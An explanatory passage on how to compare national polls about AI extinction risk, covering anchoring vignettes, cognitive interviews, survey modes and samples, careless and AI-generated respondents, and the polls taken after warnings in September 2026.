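### Vignettes, interviews and extra questions

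*Measurement Instruments in Cross-National Surveys* (Behr, Braun and Dorer, 2016) distinguishes between making questions comparable before the survey, for example with pretests, and checking their comparability afterwards through data analysis or additional surveys. Pollsters asking about extinction can use both approaches, though all the available methods rest on assumptions.

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Gary King and colleagues (2004) developed the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. In their best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The order reversed when the researchers used the ratings of the imaginary people to adjust for differences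 in how respondents used the scale.

A vignette for AI might say: "Ben thinks there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone this century. He reads articles about it, but it has not changed his plans." Respondents would say how concerned they think Ben is and how concerned they are themselves. Two of them might answer like this:

| | Respondent in country A | Respondent in country B |
|---|---|---|
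| Own concern | Somewhat concerned | Very concerned |
| Ben's concern | Not very concerned | Very concerned |
| Own concern compared with Ben's | Higher | The same |

The respondent in country B reports more concern than the one in country A but also calls Ben very concerned, so "very concerned" seems to mean a lower level of concern in country B. Compared with Ben, the respondent in country A is the more concerned of the two. Researchers could place people more precisely with several vignettes, from someone who dismisses the danger to someone who has changed careers because of it.

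The method assumes that people judge themselves and Ben by the same standard, but they may not, because they know their own feelings directly and have to infer Ben's from the description. It also assumes that people in every country understand the description in the same way. The description has to be translated too, and "a small chance" could cause the same trouble as "somewhat likely". Vignettes also make the questionnaire longer. They could introduce the idea of extinction to people who had never considered it, so the vignettes should probably come after the main question.

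Yankouskaya and colleagues propose a different kind of vignette for future surveys, in which respondents would read identical short scenarios about AI, say how they would respond and briefly explain why. This should reduce differences in what people imagine when they read a word like "companion", but it wouldn't correct for a habit of agreeing, because respondents don't also rate an imaginary person for comparison. The researchers add that the scenarios would have to be familiar in every country.

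In cognitive interviews, people answer the draft questions and explain how they understood them and chose their answers. An interviewer might ask a German speaker what *Aussterben* brought to mind, or how likely something has to be before it counts as *eher wahrscheinlich*. This is probably the best way to find a problem like the Japanese "story", which no statistical test could explain. But a few dozen interviews can't show how common a misunderstanding is, and people can't always say how they arrived at an answer. Researchers also have to interview people in every language, or they will improve only the original version.

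Few published studies of AI attitudes mention any such preparation. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 38 reported no testing of the study materials before data collection, though some of those researchers may have tested their questions without saying so. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use*, a study of how people experience water shortages, combined cognitive interviews with survey data from 4,928 people in Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Uganda and the US, and found support for equal intercepts. Water shortages are easier to ask about than AI, since people can remember whether they ran out of water. But using both methods would suit AI surveys too, because interviews can show why an item fails the statistical test.

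Pollsters can also ask several differently worded questions. For extinction, they could ask how likely it is that AI will kill all humans, whether people could always stop a dangerous AI, and whether fears of extinction are exaggerated. If one country looks more worried on all of these, the cause is unlikely to be a single badly translated word. It is also unlikely to be a habit of agreeing, because agreement signals less worry on some of the questions. However, the questions need to measure the same belief. How likely a person thinks extinction is can differ from how much it concerns them and how high a political priority they give it, so a low correlation between these answers would not prove that a translation had failed.

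When even a few extra questions are too expensive, pollsters can ask about another danger in the same format. If people in country B are more concerned than people in country A about both AI and nuclear war, by about the same amount, the way they use the scale may explain both gaps. If they are more concerned only about AI, it probably doesn't explain the gap. This assumes that people's use of the scale affects both answers equally and that the translators found equally good words for both dangers. The survey also then measures how worried people are about AI compared with nuclear war, and people in a country near a war may have good reason to be unusually worried about nuclear war.

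## Samples, survey modes and dates: checking a comparison between countries

A well-translated question can still give a misleading comparison if pollsters reach different kinds of people in each country, or interview them in different months. These problems are easier to check than translation, because most pollsters publish how and when they interviewed people. Readers can often use this information to estimate how much these differences could affect the comparison.

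### Who gets the chance to answer

In September and October 2024, Ipsos (2025) interviewed roughly 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google. One was India, where hundreds of millions of people don't use the internet. Ipsos warns in the standard notes on its international surveys that online samples in countries like India are more urban, better educated and wealthier than the population. Weighting can't fully correct this, because the only villagers in an online sample are those with a smartphone and time for surveys.

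Pollsters can reach people who are offline by telephone or in home interviews, but respondents then have to give their answers to an interviewer. Elsey and Moss suggested that some people keep the idea of extinction from AI to themselves for fear of looking silly. If so, they may be more willing to select that answer on a screen than to say it to an interviewer.

People who read a list of answer options tend to favour those near the top, while people who hear the list tend to favour the last ones. If "very concerned" always comes first, an online sample may look slightly more worried than a telephone sample with the same opinions.

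### Pew's survey of 25 countries

International surveys often combine several modes. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on surveys in 25 countries by Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. Between January and April 2025, interviewers spoke to people by telephone in 13 mostly wealthy countries and face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya and Turkey. Australians and Americans answered through panels recruited as probability samples, with nearly all the Americans responding online. The US survey took place in June, after the other surveys.

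The questionnaire described AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard about it. The share who had heard a lot ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan, and tended to be higher in countries with higher income per person (a correlation of 0.81). Comparing a rich country with a poor one therefore usually also means comparing people who have heard more about AI with people who have heard less.

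Pew next asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The last column below, calculated from Pew's figures, excludes people who did not answer this question.

| Country | Mode | Had heard nothing about AI or did not say | More concerned than excited | No answer on concern | More concerned, among those who answered |
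|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Mostly online | 5% | 50% | 1% | 51% |
| Japan | Telephone | 11% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| South Korea | Telephone | 22% | 16% | 1% | 16% |
| Israel | Face to face | 20% | 21% | 16% | 25% |
| Turkey | Face to face | 32% | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| Kenya | Face to face | 53% | 31% | 10% | 34% |
| India | Face to face | 54% | 19% | 26% | 26% |

Japan looks slightly more concerned than Turkey when missing answers are included. Leaving them out puts Turkey ahead by about four points and widens the gap between India and South Korea from three points to nearly ten.

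Low awareness doesn't fully explain the missing answers. Israelis and South Koreans were about equally likely to have heard nothing about AI, but 16% of Israelis didn't answer the question about concern, compared with 1% of South Koreans. Between 1% and 6% gave no answer in the 13 countries surveyed by telephone, compared with between 5% and 26% in the ten surveyed face to face. Interviewers in people's homes may accept "don't know" more readily, or local firms may train them differently. Pew used only one mode in nearly every country, so the effect of the mode can't be separated from that of the country in these figures.

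Many people also gave an opinion without having heard of AI. In Kenya, 53% had heard nothing about it or did not say, but only 10% gave no answer to the next question. At least 43% of Kenyan adults, compared with at least 4% of US adults, therefore described their feelings about a technology they had probably just learned of. These Kenyans had little information beyond the survey's sentence about recognising speech and pictures, while most Americans could draw on years of news.

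Pew's results for Greece give an idea of how far an online panel could go wrong. Among Greeks who are online almost constantly, 20% were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. The national figure of 47% implies that about one Greek in six belongs to the first group. If half of a panel's members did, the result would be

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 52\% = 36\%$$

That is 11 points too low. Constant users tend to be young, so weighting by age would remove part of the error, but probably not all of it.

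Some comparisons are much more reliable, such as Pew's between Italy and Germany. Pew interviewed people in both countries by telephone that spring. Similar shares of Italians and Germans had heard a lot about AI (45% and 51%), and almost everyone answered. Half of the Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 29% of the Germans. Translation and answering habits could explain part of this 21-point gap, but survey mode and awareness of AI probably explain very little.

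Pew's headline figure, a median of 34% mainly concerned, is the middle value when the 25 countries are ordered by the share of people who are mainly concerned. Greece counts as much as India, so the median doesn't mean that 34% of all people in those countries are mainly concerned.

A high response rate can also be misleading. Of the Americans whom Pew invited to the June survey, 88% answered, but all of them had already joined its panel. Only 11% of people had responded to the recruitment surveys, 73% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, and 34% of those who agreed were still active. Poushter and colleagues put the cumulative response rate at 3%. A sample with a low response rate can still be representative, but the people who answer could differ more from those who don't.

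### Random answers and rare opinions

Many opt-in panels pay their members for each survey, so some members click through without reading. Others join several times, or pretend to live in another country, to earn more. Pollsters try to catch them with attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to choose the third option. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the US policy institute AIPI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. It kept the answers of people who failed such checks but gave them less weight.

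Suppose that a share $c$ of respondents choose at random among $k$ options, and that a share $p$ of the others hold some opinion. The pollster will then find

$$\text{observed share} = (1 - c)\,p + \frac{c}{k}$$

With 5% random answerers, the results look like this:

| Share among careful respondents | Observed with two options | Observed with five options |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
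| 50% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| 80% | 78.5% | 77.0% |

The measured shares for common opinions hardly change, but with two options the share for the rarest opinion more than triples. Almost three quarters of the people who seem to hold it clicked at random. This happens because nearly everyone in the sample could choose a rare answer by mistake, while very few people hold the rare opinion and could mistakenly choose another answer.

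But careless respondents may not answer at random. Some say yes to everything, perhaps because a yes often qualifies them for more paid questions. If all of the 5% did this, an opinion held by 1% of the other respondents would appear to have almost 6% support.

The effect can also create false differences between groups. Suppose 15% of young respondents and 2% of older ones answer a yes-or-no question at random, and 1% of the careful respondents in each group answer yes. The poll will show 8% of the young and 2% of the old answering yes. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, 2024) describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of US adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own panel, which people can't sign up for, 3% of that age group agreed. In another opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed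 to operate a nuclear submarine.

In survey questions about AI, random answers distort small percentages more than large ones. In Politico's US poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, and random answers from 5% of the sample would contribute only one point of that. But when 4% of Americans named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, a similar contribution would have made up about a quarter of the result. A difference between 2% in one country and 4% in another could easily be due to the quality of their panels.

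### Answers written by AI

AI has made some of these checks obsolete. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that answers questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks and could keep its answers consistent with that person's age, education and income, so a pollster looking for contradictions would have found few. No one knows how many such programs are answering surveys in commercial panels.

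AI-generated answers distort survey results differently from random clicks. Random clicks are spread evenly over the options, while a language model picks answers that seem plausible for the person it is imitating, which could make rare opinions look even rarer. Someone who wanted a particular result could also instruct the model to produce it, and a few dozen such answers can reverse a close poll.

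Real people can also paste a question into a chatbot, most easily when it asks for an answer in their own words. This could affect the Existential Risk Observatory's series on how many people name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction. A chatbot would probably include AI in its answer, so growing use of chatbots could raise measured awareness even if people's own thoughts stayed the same. The Observatory could check this by repeating the question by telephone.

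A panel that recruits people from randomly chosen addresses is better protected against fake respondents, because nobody can enrol large numbers of invented people in it. Its members can still use a chatbot to answer, but they have little reason to when a question only requires clicking one of three options.

### Before and after September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI systems could escape meaningful human control. According to *Anket*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, by 16 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for slower development and Donald Trump had spoken of a conspiracy.

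Pollsters reacted quickly. Politico's US poll ran from 13 to 15 September, and YouGov asked Americans about AI from 18 to 21 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and a Quinnipiac University poll followed later that month. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

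All these polls show what people thought after the warnings. To find out whether the warnings changed people's minds, pollsters need an earlier result for the same question, and no such result exists for questions written in response to the warnings.

Comparing a result with an earlier one from a different poll may not show whether opinion has changed, because the questions may differ. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a poll that ended on 3 June, 27% of registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In a different poll in mid-September, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But a person who puts the risk at 20% could call it moderate without calling extinction likely, so the same people could have produced both figures on the same day.

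YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings and refers to them in its introduction, so readers may conclude that the warnings caused the increase in worry. To judge how much the warnings contributed, readers need to know when YouGov last asked the same questions and how the answers were already changing.

Suppose 40% of Britons had been worried in March and 50% were worried in mid-September. If worry had already been rising by one point a month, six of the ten points would have come without any warnings. With 2,000 people in each poll, sampling error could change the result by about three points in either direction. The effect of the warnings would then be between one and seven points. If YouGov had asked the question in late August, the trend to subtract would be much smaller.

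Such trends are realistic, since YouGov's American series rose by six points in three months of 2025. The 19-point rise among liberals is even harder to attribute to events in September 2026, because it is measured from 2023. In the meantime, people had used chatbots, read about layoffs and lived through a presidential election.

Researchers can better estimate the effect of an event if it happens while a survey is under way, by comparing people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020) examine this method in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*. A survey that ran from 5 to 11 September would have suited this method well. But the two groups have to be alike, and people who answer an invitation on the first day may be keener on surveys, or on technology, than those who need a reminder.

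Even then, the result would apply only to people's first reaction. The British poll took place in a week when the subject was in the news, and some respondents may have returned to their earlier view by Christmas. Repeating the questions after one, three and six months would show how much of the change lasted.

A trend from before September would help too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 members of a US probability panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. If it asks them a third time, researchers could compare the change since the summer with the change between the first two surveys. They still couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's warning from the effects of company heads' warnings or the president's reply, because all of these came within days of each other.

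Readers also need to check the date of the interviews rather than the date of publication. In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) found that majorities in 11 countries supported an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the UK. They call the data "a baseline, not a reaction". Their article appeared in October 2026, a month after the warnings, but the interviews took place in spring 2024.

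### One questionnaire in six countries

Politico's poll also covered Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, gives 62.3% for France and adds that only the Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see such a risk. Since the US figure was 63%, the 65% figure is probably for Canada or the UK.

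The shared questionnaire avoids several problems that make other comparisons unreliable. The outcome and answer options were the same everywhere, apart from translation, so readers don't have to guess whether "concerned" in one country corresponds to "likely" in another. One firm, Public First, also oversaw all the surveys. If the other samples were about as large as the American one (2,064 people), chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three points between two countries. In that case, the eight-point gap between the US and the lowest country needs another explanation.

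Translation might explain the two lower figures, since both countries answered in languages other than English. But France did too, and its figure was level with the US. If the German questionnaire used *mäßig* for "moderate", the word could suggest a fairly small amount. More people would then have been willing to choose it, which would have raised the German figure rather than lowered it. The exact wording in each language would show whether translation raised or lowered the figures.

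Excluding people who gave no answer could widen the gap. In the US, 15% gave no answer. If the country with 55% was also the one where 33% saw little or no risk, 12% gave no answer there. Among people who did answer, the figures would then be 74% in the US and 62.5% in the other country, so the gap would grow from 8 points to almost 12.

The samples may also differ in ways that weighting doesn't correct, because an online panel in Spain may attract different kinds of people than one in Canada. People surveyed in the same week may also have seen different news. The warnings came mostly from American companies, so Americans may have heard far more about them than Spaniards. This could explain part of the gap even if people in both countries would react to the same news in the same way.

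Americans were also more likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain, which the combined figure of 55% to 65% doesn't show. In the US 17% gave that answer, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. If that is a simple average of the countries, the other five averaged 11%. The American share choosing "moderate", 26%, was almost exactly the six-country average, so Americans differed more in how certain they were than in whether they saw a risk at all.

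For a study published in June, Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including five of these six. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). The same firm ran both surveys, but the June result can't be used as a baseline for September's, because someone can see a moderate risk of catastrophe and still worry more about rent.

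Comparing countries through foreign news reports also means comparing journalists' wording, which can introduce differences that weren't in the questionnaire. Respondents to the American version could say that development should pause, but Vesti.az writes in Russian that people want it to slow down. Anadolu Ajansı reports that a third of Americans called the risk moderate, although the figure was 26%. It also says that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters called the risk moderate, but that figure includes everyone who saw *at least* a moderate risk. Loupia's headline calls the risk "real", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports it as a fear.

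### Switzerland and Sweden, step by step

No shared questionnaire exists for another tempting comparison, that 45% of Swiss but only 28.4% of Swedes expect human-level AI. The two surveys differed in nearly every respect:

| | Switzerland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life | As good as humans at all types of jobs |
| Answer options | Agree, disagree, don't know | Will happen, will not happen |
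| Population | Internet users aged 14 and over | Adults |
| Mode | Online | Online or on paper |
| Who answered | Members of two online panels | 25.4% of the people invited |
| Year | 2025 | 2024 |

The two percentages differ by almost 17 points, and the margin of error for that difference is about four points, so chance is easy to rule out.

The difference in milestones is the most serious obstacle, because no calculation can convert answers about one milestone into answers about the other. AI researchers' forecast moved by 69 years when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks, so a 17-point gap in answers about two such different milestones would not be surprising.

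The answer options leave almost as much uncertainty. In Switzerland, 27% chose "don't know", an option Swedish respondents didn't have. If these Swiss respondents had been forced to choose, the share expecting the milestone could have been between 45% and 72%, and the gap between 17 and 44 points. If they had split in the same proportions as the other Swiss respondents, the share would have been 62% and the gap 33 points.

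Other details of the format could shrink the gap. The Swiss responded to a statement, which may have added about eight points to their figure because people tend to agree with statements. Some Swedes gave no usable answer, and if they had all said that the milestone would be reached, the Swedish figure would be 34.5%. If both effects were that large and every Swiss "don't know" meant no, the figures would be 37% for Switzerland and 34.5% for Sweden. That combination is unlikely, but it shows that the format alone could account for nearly the whole gap.

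The difference in population matters much less. Suppose that 5% of Swiss people are offline and only 20% of them would agree with the statement. Including them would lower the Swiss figure from 45% to just under 44%. If those aged 14 to 17 make up 5% of the sample and agree as often as people in their twenties, leaving them out would lower the figure by another half point.

The modes were also similar, as neither country's survey used interviewers. People can look ahead and skip questions more easily on a paper questionnaire, but there is no obvious reason this would make them doubt machines.

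In Sweden, about three quarters of the people invited did not take part. For the true Swedish figure to match the Swiss 45%, the share expecting the milestone among these people, $x$, would have to satisfy

$$0.254 \times 28.4\% + 0.746 \times x = 45\%$$

This gives 51%, so people who didn't answer would have to be almost twice as likely to expect the milestone as those who did. That seems unlikely, though a smaller difference could explain a few percentage points. The Swiss survey used panels whose members had already agreed to take surveys, so it has no comparable response rate. If people who join online panels are keener on technology, the Swiss figure is too high by an unknown amount.

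The last difference is that the surveys were a year apart. AI improved considerably in that time, and expectations may have risen in both countries. Sacher and colleagues found a five-point rise within a month in the US. That rise may have been partly chance, but a year is long enough for the gap to matter when comparing the countries.

Given these checks, the two surveys don't show whether the Swiss or the Swedes are more likely to expect human-level AI. They do show that in each country, more than a quarter but less than half of the people who answered expected machines to reach the milestone they had read about. Comparisons within one survey, such as the one between Swiss men and women, are also more reliable than comparisons between the two countries.

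The cheapest way to settle the comparison would be to give each wording to a random half of respondents in each country's next survey, then compare the countries on one wording at a time.

### How few extinction questions match

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* shows that pollsters have rarely asked matching questions about extinction. It collects 1,785 questions from 50 countries and sorts those with similar meanings into 37 groups, so that readers can compare opinion over time and between countries. The groups contain 856 questions in total, so more than half of the collection seems to have no match.

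Three groups deal with extinction:

| Group | Questions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about extinction from AI | 3 | 1 |
| Perception of the risk of extinction from AI | 5 | 2 |
| Concern about extinction or catastrophic risk from AI | 13 | 10 |

Together they contain 21 questions, or 1.2% of the collection. Only 18 of these are in groups that cover more than one country, and 13 of the 18 are in a group that also includes catastrophes people would survive. That leaves five questions, from two countries, for comparing answers about extinction alone. By contrast, the group on people's general feelings about AI has 161 questions from 37 countries.

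Even questions in the same group may be worded differently, because Ready Research matches them by meaning. Two questions about "concern" could offer different answer options or come from different years. The ten-country group has 13 questions, so most of its countries contributed only one, which is too few to show a trend within a country.

The three questions about capability, on the likelihood of AGI or superintelligence, all come from one country, so they cannot replace the comparison between Switzerland and Sweden either.
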